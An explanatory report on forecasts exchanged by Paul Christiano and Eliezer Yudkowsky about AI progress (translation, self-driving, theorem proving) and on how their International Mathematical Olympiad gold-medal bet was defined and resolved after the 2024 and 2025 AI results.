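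Christiano had also made the narrower claim that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever innovation that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed that test, and Christiano at first doubted it. He then checked the original paper and found that the transformer had matched earlier English–German translation systems with roughly 100 times less computing, and English–French systems with about ten times less. He called both this and AlphaFold evidence against his view. But he expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. He thought gains in translation were already limited to less than tenfold, and expected the limit to fall below twofold for any task that could transform the world.

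Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fourfold gain from a single idea equals 16 months of ordinary progress. In 2023, Davidson and other researchers surveyed techniques for improving finished models and found that most helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it twentyfold. These gains were on particular tasks, and Christiano had cared about measures that many people were already working to improve, but they suggest he underestimated how much single ideas would still contribute. None of these ideas gave its inventor a lead of years. DeepSeek published a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 about four months after o1-preview appeared.

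### Forecasts for translation, driving and mathematics

In the 4 November conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky for a question about 2024 and promised to answer with his median guess. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to the artist almost seamlessly through a machine translator. He then asked about self-driving cars. The table gives Christiano's answers and the forecasts about particular tasks from their conversations in late September.

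| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 2024, real-time text translation about as good as an above-average bilingual typist (Christiano) | Roughly right for widely spoken languages |
| Probably speech as well, with more delay and at higher cost (Christiano) | Right |
| No integration into standard video calls by 2024 (Christiano) | Partly right: some services had translated captions, but spoken translation mostly came in 2025 |
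| Google has a reasonably large lead in translation (Christiano) | Wrong |
| A price of about $0.01 a word (Christiano) | About 80 times Google's list price |
| Total revenue of tens of millions of dollars a year (Christiano) | Almost certainly too low |
| One-third chance that Tesla has full self-driving in 2024, and then probably a value above $3 trillion (Christiano) | Tesla's system still needed a human supervisor |
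| If Tesla succeeds, two-thirds chance that Waymo operates in many cities (Christiano) | Tesla did not succeed |
| If Tesla fails, 10% chance that Waymo covers about half of big US cities (Christiano) | Waymo was open to the public in only three metropolitan areas |
| A tenfold win by DeepMind over Google Brain in translation within a year would be "a significant strike" against Christiano (Christiano) | No such result appeared, and Google merged the two groups in 2023 |
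| One-third chance of a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before sustained world growth of 7% a year (Christiano) | Still open |
| Chance of such a proof before the end of the world: 65% if AI takes relatively long, 40% if it takes about five years (Yudkowsky) | Still open |

Christiano forecast the abilities of machine translation well, but was less accurate about the business. Google's standard price in 2024 was $20 per million characters, or about $0.00012 a word. Investors valued DeepL, a German translation company, at $2 billion that year, which would make little sense if the whole market earned only tens of millions. He had warned that he hadn't thought much about his answers and that his guesses would be easy to beat.

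Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on machine translation worldwide, mostly making tiny improvements. He thought GPT-3 must understand language well enough to translate very well if somebody worked out how to use that understanding. Christiano expected Google to lead by training a large language model and fine-tuning it for translation. In the 2024 contest of the main machine translation conference, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners for most language pairs. Yudkowsky was right that the ability would come from a general language model. Christiano was right that the method would be a large model with heavy investment behind it, but wrong about Google's lead. Neither had given a probability that a company outside the translation business would win.

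For cars, Christiano's numbers imply a 60% chance (2/3 × 0.9) that Tesla would fail and Waymo would cover fewer than half of big cities, which is what happened. Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, and he said he would also predict little profit in the translation market. These forecasts are therefore some evidence about Christiano's judgment, but they can't be used to compare it with Yudkowsky's.

The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, is the only case in the table with probabilities from both men. Yudkowsky chose it because a proof would bring in little money, so he thought AI might find one before the economy changed much. But their probabilities refer to different events. Yudkowsky mainly doubted that 7% growth would ever come before the end of the world, and he was not confident that there would be a proof at all. Christiano then said that a proof would not surprise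 him much, because 7% growth would come close enough to the end to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from weak to superhuman ability at a task, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano agreed that this would take years in new fields, rather than the decades it had taken in both games. Competitive programming fits that forecast. DeepMind's AlphaCode performed like a middling human contestant in early 2022, and in December 2024 OpenAI reported a rating for its o3 model that placed it among the top 1% of contestants. Both men expected something like this, so it does not favour either.

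Cotra wanted Yudkowsky to bet that scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, would rise faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky would not necessarily predict a break in a trend that already had two years of data, and he feared that Christiano would base his forecast on the same trend. If he bet at all, he preferred to bet on a group of such trends, some of which might break upwards.

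Yudkowsky might have won on the MATH benchmark alone. The best score in the original 2021 paper was 6.9%. That summer the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters, who expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% that month. Christiano never gave a figure for MATH, so it is unclear how much this result would have counted against him. He had offered instead to forecast how long AI would take to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, and the two finally exchanged odds on this subject.

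## The Mathematical Olympiad bet: how the odds and terms were set

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, came up in late November 2021 in comments that Yudkowsky and Christiano exchanged under a chat log MIRI had just published. Christiano had remarked that theorem proving, in which a program searches for mathematical proofs, might be a useful indicator of what large models can do, because finding out would not require spending billions of dollars. Yudkowsky suspected that he was more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving, at least about amazing demonstrations that earn no money. He asked what Christiano expected theorem provers to be unable to do within five years.

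### From 1% to 8%

Christiano replied that the IMO Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". A group of researchers had set this challenge, which is to build an AI that wins a gold medal within the time limits for human contestants. The AI receives the problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and must write its proofs in Lean. Its developers must release it as open source before the contest starts.

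Christiano meant to forecast theorem proving by drawing roughly straight lines through results such as those of gpt-f, an OpenAI theorem prover. His median guess was that in five years programs would solve 10% of the problems on the IMO shortlist, from which the jury picks each year's paper. He left out geometry and three-variable inequalities, which he considered much easier for machines.

Yudkowsky thought theorem proving had a lot of unused potential. The existing algorithms seemed a bit weird to him, and he suspected that the field lacked a key idea, as Go had before AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search. He wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023, followed by an AI winning the IMO challenge in 2024. Christiano said that a win in 2024 would surprise him at about the 1% level, or even more. He asked Yudkowsky for his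 own probability, because if it was only 2%, they would do better to discuss something more likely.

A commenter noted that Metaculus put the chance of the Grand Challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky replied, "Ha! Okay then," and gave "at least 16%", adding that he would have to look into the subject before he could say how much more. He later said he had seen a Metaculus forecast, thought "lol wut" and doubled it. The 16% was therefore a quick judgment that other people were too pessimistic, rather than an estimate based on the state of theorem proving.

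The Metaculus forecast also covered a narrower event than Yudkowsky had in mind, because it required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his own figure was for the technical ability alone. Christiano did not care about open source either, and pointed out that a winning AI would probably not be open. If the forecasters had read the condition and thought a winning AI had an even chance of meeting it, their 8% implied a 16% chance of the technical ability, the same as Yudkowsky's figure. Barnett guessed that most of them had not noticed the condition, in which case Yudkowsky really did think the ability was twice as likely as they did.

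Christiano thought a little more, still without looking at any problems, and raised his estimate to 2% for the next three years and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky then asked how far ahead he could rule things out. He was thinking of sceptics who say that something will not happen within five or ten years. They are right in most years, but they keep saying it until about two years before it happens. Christiano answered that he had no fixed horizon and would become less confident as results got closer. He considered four years short in this case. Theorem proving had received so little money that developers could multiply their spending many times, and it had almost no record of progress to extrapolate from.

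Neither man expected an AI to win. Barnett proposed an easier target, such as a certain rank in the contest, that Yudkowsky would consider well over 50% likely and Christiano less than 50% likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years to which he gave a 75% chance and Christiano 25%. He preferred to start with small disagreements and perhaps collect several.

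### How an AI could win gold on the easier problems

IMO contestants attempt three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (counting and arranging things), geometry and number theory. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. The jury sets the medal thresholds after marking so that about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

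The gold threshold depends on how hard that year's exam was. Four complete solutions earn 28 points, which was enough for gold in 2017, when the threshold was 25, but not in 2018, when it was 31. A human with four solutions can often make up the missing points with partial answers. An AI gets no partial credit under the Grand Challenge, so it needs a fifth complete solution whenever the threshold is above 28.

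Christiano relied on his memories of attending the 2008 IMO when he gave his 4%. He thought gold usually took five solutions and bronze three. He also guessed that simple automation with no deep learning could solve 5–10% of the problems, and that modest progress and a somewhat serious effort could raise this to 20–40%, or about one or two problems per paper. He then looked up ten recent papers and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. The table compares his verdicts with the gold thresholds.

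| Paper | Gold threshold | Complete solutions needed | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28 | 4 | Seems possible |
| 2012 | 28 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2013 | 31 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2014 | 29 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2015 | 26 | 4 | Seems possible |
| 2016 | 29 | 5 | Probably not possible |
| 2017 | 25 | 4 | Tough but possible |
| 2018 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
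| 2019 | 31 | 5 | Tough but possible |
| 2020 | 31 | 5 | Unlikely |

He had underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. Both of the papers he thought a machine might well manage needed only four solutions, and the four papers he thought it unlikely to manage needed five. An AI would also get four attempts, one each year from 2022 to 2025. If two papers in ten are of the easier kind, the chance of at least one in those four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. An AI that could never solve the hardest problems might therefore win gold in a year with an easier paper.

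Christiano also thought the contest might attract effort. If DeepMind or OpenAI made a serious attempt, he expected at least an honourable mention and a reasonable chance of bronze. The publicity from that might bring in funding for a larger team, which could then win gold through further work or with the help of an easy exam.

Christiano called the papers "much easier than I expected" and said he deserved to lose some points for his 4% whatever happened. His final figures were 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem on a paper. He admitted that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him. No AI result had come out in the meantime, so the rise from 1% to 8% within about a week mostly reflected what he had learned about the exam. In 2025, he attributed his first figures to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for machines, and noted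 that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most.

Christiano suggested two side bets that were more closely related to the argument about takeoff. If an AI did win gold, he gave only a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems, and guessed that Yudkowsky would think it more likely to jump past the human level. If an AI solved at least three problems, Christiano thought he could name a fairly narrow class of algorithms with a 50% chance of including the best method, and guessed that Yudkowsky would spread his probability over a wider range. Yudkowsky gave no numbers for either bet, so winning gold was the only outcome for which both men gave odds.

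### Which problem counts as the hardest

Christiano wanted the separate 4% forecast because gold depended so much on the luck of the paper. His more confident belief was that the hardest IMO problems, and especially those that fit no standard method, would be very difficult for machines. He would have liked to pick the hardest problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule in advance:

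- Use problem 6, unless one of the exceptions applies.
- Use problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry.
- Use problem 3 if it is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

The exceptions exist because problems that are hard for people may be routine for a computer. A program can describe a geometry problem with coordinates, turn each condition into a polynomial equation, and check by algebra whether the conclusion follows. This takes little ingenuity but far too much calculation for most contestants. Combinatorics problems usually can't be solved by such a procedure.

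On the 2024 Olympiad paper, for example, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule picks problem 3, which DeepMind's systems did not solve. DeepMind's AlphaProof did solve problems 1, 2 and 6, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, and almost no human contestants solved problem 6.

Commenters found gaps in the rule after Christiano restated it in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. One pointed to problem 3 from 2005, an inequality in three variables. Computers can often prove such inequalities by rewriting the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, *x*² + *y*² + *z*² is always at least *xy* + *yz* + *zx*, because the difference equals ½[(*x* − *y*)² + (*y* − *z*)² + (*z* − *x*)²]. If the rule selected a problem like this, a standard tool might solve it in one line.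 The commenter thought the AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem, as Christiano had defined it, than to win gold.

Christiano largely accepted this. He put the chance of such an inequality in the hardest position at 2–3% a year, or roughly 10% over four contests, and gave a serious effort a 50% chance of solving it. Together these give about 5%, more than the 4% he had given for all routes combined. He said he might ask for a better rule if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on the hardest problem, and that otherwise people could fairly count such a failure against him. One alternative he mentioned was to ask someone who had not seen the AI's results which problem looked hardest for a machine.

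Another commenter objected from the opposite side. He had won a high IMO silver medal and served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest with even harder problems. He thought a program could probably already solve most IMO geometry problems once somebody had translated the text into algebra. On a paper with two geometry problems, that would earn 14 points. Solving the easiest combinatorics problem and one problem from algebra or number theory would bring the total to 28. He thought it more than 50% likely that AI could solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024, citing recent progress in programming contests.

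His best example was the 2015 exam. It had two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation to solve in whole numbers, and an equation whose unknown is a function. A specialized program might have solved all five for 35 points, nine more than it needed for gold, without being able to attempt problem 6. He concluded that gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, so their probabilities, 8% and 4%, were too close together. Christiano found this "quite plausible". This objection mattered more than the one about inequalities because it concerned the figure the two men had bet on and because, if he was right, a program might win gold with little general reasoning ability.

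### The terms in February 2022

In early February 2022, OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved many problems from American school contests and two adapted from the IMO. In response, Christiano wrote down the predictions and offered a final chance to change them. He did not plan to revise his own figures, but said he would be happy for Yudkowsky to revise his over the next few weeks.

Christiano defined the event as an AI built before the contest being able to win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Without much thought, he gave a further 20% to an AI winning bronze or silver but not gold. He did not think such a result should earn Yudkowsky any credit unless Yudkowsky made a forecast about it beforehand.

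Christiano also wanted an exact figure from Yudkowsky, because "at least 16%" is hard to score. A forecaster who says "at least 16%" can claim to have meant 30% after a success and 16% after a failure. At 30%, a gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of 3.75 (0.30/0.08), compared with 2 at 16%, but a failure would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 1.31 (0.92/0.70), compared with 1.10. Christiano emailed him and then announced in the comments that he was treating the prediction as "16% flat".

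The two probabilities were still for slightly different events. Yudkowsky's 16% was for the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, and he suggested that an AI might demonstrate it on past IMO problems it had not seen in training. Christiano's 8% was for an AI that existed before a contest and could win gold at it. A system finished in October 2025 that then earned a gold-level score on that July's paper would have counted under Yudkowsky's wording but not under Christiano's.

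Christiano later said he would have raised his estimate to about 10% if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper, and far higher if it could attempt any past paper at any time. He thought he and Yudkowsky had obviously not meant past papers. But Yudkowsky's remark about unseen past problems comes close to including them, so part of the gap between 8% and 16% may have come from the wording. Yudkowsky never corrected the 2022 version, so it is reasonable to hold him to it.

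### How Christiano would judge the result

Other people had reason to care about the terms because they were betting on them too. Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, had a market on the outcome from February 2022. In 2025, before that year's contest, Christiano set out how he would decide, in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede or claim victory based on whether there was a credible public announcement about the 2025 paper. He added these conditions:

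- **Proofs.** The AI could write in a formal language or in ordinary mathematical prose. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit.
- **Translation.** People could put the problems into formal language, as long as their version gave no real help to a human contestant. If a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer itself.
- **Marking.** Only complete solutions counted, though he did not want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. He expected the company to mark its own AI's proofs and would accept any defensible result. In a truly unclear case he would settle the question at his own probability that a jury would have given enough full marks for gold.
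- **Existence before the contest.** The developers had to have written the software, built the computer cluster and chosen the settings before they saw the problems. They could not run a hundred attempts and report the best one.
- **Delay.** If the attempt took place within a week of the contest, and nothing showed that the company had adjusted its system after a failure, he would give it the benefit of the doubt.

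The time limit was four and a half hours for each day's three problems. Companies might report only how long the AI took on each problem it solved, so Christiano added a rule that assumes it divided its remaining time equally among the others. If an AI solves problem 4 almost instantly, for example, the other two problems get two and a quarter hours each. If it then solves one of them and fails on the last, the solution counts if it took two hours but not if it took three. The limit could easily have decided the bet, since a commenter under *AI achieves silver medal standard* noted that DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some of the 2024 problems.

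Traders had meanwhile argued about whether results on past Olympiad papers should count. One thought a new OpenAI model should count if it earned gold on the 2024 paper without having seen the problems. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. Christiano settled this on Manifold by saying he would now judge only on the 2025 paper and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

The market had a slightly looser rule than the bet. Its creator said on Manifold that he would pay out if either man acknowledged a success, even if the other disagreed, and he kept the end of 2025 as the deadline. If an AI had succeeded in the autumn, people who bet on AI could have won the market while Christiano still thought he had won the bet. Nobody had to resolve such a disagreement, because OpenAI announced in July 2025, in a thread reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that its model had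 scored 35 points, enough for gold.

### What other forecasters expected

Christiano was uneasy about having the more unusual view. He believed that most people in deep learning, even those with no inside knowledge of theorem-proving projects, would give a probability above 16%. He guessed that most AI academics would agree with him, but was not sure. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view, since a success would then have been more informative about Yudkowsky's particular way of thinking.

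The table compares the figures people gave in 2021 and 2022. The events are similar but not identical.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, with the open-source condition | November 2021 | About 8% |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16%, later treated as 16% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| A commenter under Christiano's post | 2022 | 30% |
| Manifold traders | February 2022 | 58%, then 40% |
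| Domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | 2.3% |

The commenter who said 30% had no detailed argument, just an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. The early Manifold prices are weak evidence because a single trader moved the market from 58% to 40%. The trader thought 40% was still too high, but complained that betting against the AI would lock up his stake for years. Traders who can use their money elsewhere have little reason to correct prices in a market that takes so long to pay out.

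The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a better comparison. It rewarded 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives their Olympiad forecasts. The domain experts' probability of an AI gold medal was almost exactly the same as Christiano's, while the superforecasters' was less than a third of his and about a seventh of Yudkowsky's.

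The superforecasters were this sceptical even though they had more evidence than Christiano and Yudkowsky had in November 2021. By the summer of 2022, OpenAI's prover had solved its first IMO problems and Google's Minerva had far exceeded expectations on the MATH benchmark. Christiano's estimate was low compared with those of people who followed deep learning closely, but not compared with those of professional forecasters.

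The wording still made a large difference just before the 2025 contest. On 12 July, traders gave a 45% chance that the market on the bet would pay out. Three days earlier, traders gave only a 12% chance in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, which required the developers to have released the model, or described it in detail in a public paper, before the contest. That market had very few traders, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But the gap fits Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that a publication condition could make a correct forecast about ability count as wrong.

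## How the Olympiad bet and similar bets resolved

The Olympiad bet resolved in Yudkowsky's favour in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored exactly enough points for gold. DeepMind had come within a point of gold in 2024, but its systems had taken far longer than the bet allowed. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem on at least one of the four papers from 2022 to 2025, and no AI did.

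### DeepMind's silver in 2024

In July 2024 DeepMind tried two systems on that year's Olympiad problems. They solved four of the six completely and earned nothing on the other two, for a total of 28 points, one short of the gold threshold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the problem selection committee, marked the proofs.

AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6. DeepMind had used a language model to turn about a million mathematics problems into roughly 100 million statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. DeepMind had used the same general method to train AlphaZero on board games. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, practising on variations of each problem until it could prove the original. A second system,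 AlphaGeometry 2, solved problem 4. It combines a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts step by step.

People translated the contest problems into formal language by hand, which the bet allowed as long as the translation gave no real help. Problems 1, 2 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof, and Gowers explained that AlphaProof had found the answers itself. Some readers had wrongly suspected that the translations supplied them. Problem 1, for example, asks for every real number *α* such that ⌊*α*⌋ + ⌊2*α*⌋ + … + ⌊*nα*⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. If *α* = 2, the sum is *n*(*n* + 1), which always works. If *α* = 1, the sum for *n* = 2 is 3, which doesn't. The answer is the even whole numbers, and knowing that in advance makes the problem much easier.

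The result still fell short of the bet's terms on both score and time. Christiano gave no partial credit, so earning the missing point required a fifth full solution. The same four solutions would have scored enough for gold in 2015 or 2017, but the time limit would have ruled them out. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4 in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on its problems. Only problem 4 was certainly solved within the length of a contest session, and it alone would earn seven points and an honourable mention.

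One commenter called the time limit a bit of a cop-out, because DeepMind could probably have split the search among more computers. Another replied that DeepMind would have had to actually do so. The second commenter was right about the bet, which depended on what a system could do in four and a half hours. But the first commenter's point was a good reason to expect a faster system soon, and traders on Manifold raised the chance of gold by the end of 2025 to about 69%.

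Christiano had said in advance that he would give Yudkowsky no credit for a silver medal. In 2025 he wrote on Manifold that the problems AI solved in 2024 matched fairly well the kinds he had thought it was most likely to solve, such as geometry and equations with an unknown function. He estimated that solving those kinds of problems would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

### Two gold-level scores in 2025

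Contestants sat the 2025 papers on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem 6. Its score was 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. According to his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on a score.

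Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems two days later. Its system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning at once and can combine them. It also worked in prose within the time limit. The IMO's own coordinators marked its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that Google DeepMind had "reached the much-desired milestone".

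Neither company needed people to translate the problems or used a system that works only in a formal language. Google prepared its model for the contest by training it further on theorem-proving data, giving it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and adding general hints about how to approach IMO questions. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the IMO. Outsiders could not check that claim, which matters for judging how general the model's ability was, but the bet did not require a general system.

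The marking mattered more than usual because both companies scored 35, the minimum for gold, and losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant a silver. Readers complained that OpenAI's proofs were hard to follow. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a critic who compared their style to an unpractised speaker muttering reassurances to himself. Mathematicians could check OpenAI's published proofs for errors, but OpenAI had chosen its own examiners. Google's official marks are therefore stronger evidence that an AI reached gold.

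A third company, the start-up Harmonic, announced on 28 July that its system Aristotle had also solved five problems. Harmonic's proofs were in Lean, so a computer could check every step.

### The argument over the announcements

OpenAI had not taken part in the IMO's arrangements for AI companies, and its early announcement annoyed some people involved in the contest. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, said that companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. He quoted a coordinator for problem 6, who said that the jury and coordinators generally thought the timing was "rude and inappropriate".

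Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a member of the IMO's board had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. He said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to invite it to a formal version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said nobody had offered it a version in prose.

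The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI may have kept its promise to the one person it asked without knowing what the IMO had agreed with other companies. Samin's source thought OpenAI could have joined the meeting if it had contacted the IMO in advance. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* puts OpenAI's announcement after the closing ceremony and before the closing party, although some accounts put it before the ceremony.

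Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, repeated and then corrected an unconfirmed report that Google's publicity staff had held up the news. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had waited because the IMO's board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to receive their acclaim first. The IMO then gave Google permission to announce on 21 July, a week before the date Samin had mentioned.

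### Checking the results against the terms

Christiano explained before the contest how he would judge the bet. The table applies his main conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Yes, according to three medallists OpenAI chose | Yes, according to IMO coordinators |
| Four and a half hours for each day's problems | Yes, by the company's account | Yes, by the company's account |
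| No helpful translation by people | The model read the official text | The model read the official text |
| System existed before the contest | Not independently checked | Not independently checked |
| One final proof per problem, with no human choice among attempts | Few details published | Parallel reasoning, which the terms allowed |
| Attempt within a week of the contest | Announced three days after the second exam | Announced five days after the second exam |

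The main doubt is when each company settled on its system. Brown said OpenAI's result was "brand new", used recently developed techniques, and surprised even many of his colleagues. A team that finishes its system just before a contest could also adjust it soon after seeing the problems. But both companies met Christiano's standard for getting the benefit of the doubt, because they announced their results within a week and nothing suggested that they had made such an adjustment.

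The IMO's confirmation does not remove this doubt, because the coordinators examined only the proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people helped. The claims that the systems kept to the time limit and had no human help therefore depend on the companies' own statements, even for Google.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that small changes in a contest's format can greatly affect the score. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions, lets six students work on a problem together, or submits only their best solutions. A leader could also withdraw the team without telling anyone if it did badly. Tao declined to comment on any company's own results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

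Christiano's terms covered most of these changes. They ruled out extra days and helpful rewriting, but allowed parallel work and automatic selection of the best proof, with any amount of computing. They did not rule out silent withdrawal, and he had said that any number of companies could make separate attempts. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of a lucky gold, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Such luck is a poor explanation for 2025, because two large laboratories announced the same score on the same five problems within three days. Failures elsewhere would not have changed the outcome anyway, because the bet was about whether any AI could win gold.

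### The open-source condition

The 2025 results did not meet the open-source condition of the IMO Grand Challenge, because OpenAI and Google both used unreleased models. OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both set this condition aside in 2021, so it did not affect their bet.

It did affect people who had bet on similar questions. The Manifold market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on 29 July. Its creator cited results from MathArena, which tests public models on new contest problems. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 31%, or 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 11.9%, or five points.

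Two researchers then reported that they had got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the problems with a more elaborate procedure. A Manifold trader pointed to a footnote in which they said they had given small hints for problems 1 and 2. The creator of the public-access market refused to count the result because of the hints, and because people who know the solutions can unintentionally steer a model towards them. He promised that if a new way of prompting the public models of 2025 earned gold on the 2025 paper, and then gold or nearly gold on the 2026 paper, he would pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won.

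A real-money market, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, would pay out only if the Grand Challenge or a separate prize for open models showed that an AI had won. Traders bought "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, which makes sense only if they thought the laboratories' gold-medal results did not count. Yudkowsky's forecast would have been judged wrong under such a condition, as he had feared in 2021.

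### How the bet itself was settled

On the Manifold market about the bet, the estimated chance of a payout fell from about 85% earlier in the year to around 40–50% in the week before OpenAI's announcement, as the contest approached without news of a good enough system. It rose to 93% after the announcement. One commenter thought the result did not yet meet the bet's terms but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it already showed the "technical capability" he had forecast.

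A later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* says that the market resolved yes "with Paul confirming". Confirmation from either Christiano or Yudkowsky was enough. Before the contest, Yudkowsky had written on Manifold that he expected the two of them to "figure out how that settled from our own viewpoints", and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail to resolve the market.

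Traders had worried for years about what would happen if Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed on how the bet resolved. Manifold closed a cash-prize version of the market because its terms were not precise enough. The two men had worded the bet differently, but an AI that existed before the contest and won gold at it satisfied both versions.

### The hardest problem

Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem selects problem 6 in two of the four contests. In the other two, one of his exceptions applies, so the rule selects problem 3.

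| Contest | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest by the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | No laboratory announced a serious attempt |
| 2023 | Algebra | Geometry | Problem 3 | No laboratory announced a serious attempt |
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | Problem 3 | DeepMind's systems did not solve it |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | Problem 6 | Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind solved it |

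The event Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen, but the one he gave an 8% chance did. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so this result cannot be used to compare their forecasts.

The result for 2024 depends on the rule's exception for algebra. Only five human contestants fully solved problem 6 that year, and DeepMind called it the hardest problem on the paper. If Christiano's rule had always chosen problem 6, AlphaProof would have solved the chosen problem, though probably not within four and a half hours. But he had written the exception down in 2021, and AlphaProof's results fit the reasoning behind it, since both problems it missed were combinatorics.

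The 2025 result is clearer. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes the unsolved problem as much harder than anything an AI system had solved before. The task was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. No standard calculation gives the answer, so this was the kind of problem Christiano had in mind.

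None of the four selected problems was the kind of inequality that one commenter had warned about in 2022. A former juror had thought an AI was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, and he was right. Both laboratories scored 35 points without solving the final combinatorics problem, as he had imagined an AI doing on the 2015 exam. However, he had pictured a specialized program, and the successful systems were language models that wrote prose.

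### Other people's bets

Some people had bet on an Olympiad gold at odds that implied a much higher probability. In early 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, took the other side. Their terms were close to those of a Metaculus question but dropped the open-source condition. The AI had to succeed on the most recent IMO paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute.

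The July 2025 results met those terms even if "by 2026" meant before 2026 began. The winner had thought the chance was above one half. If it had been 16%, Yudkowsky's 2021 estimate, a bettor on the winner's side would have lost $340 on average (0.84 × $500 − 0.16 × $500). But by 2023, people had seen much more progress than Yudkowsky had when he made that estimate.

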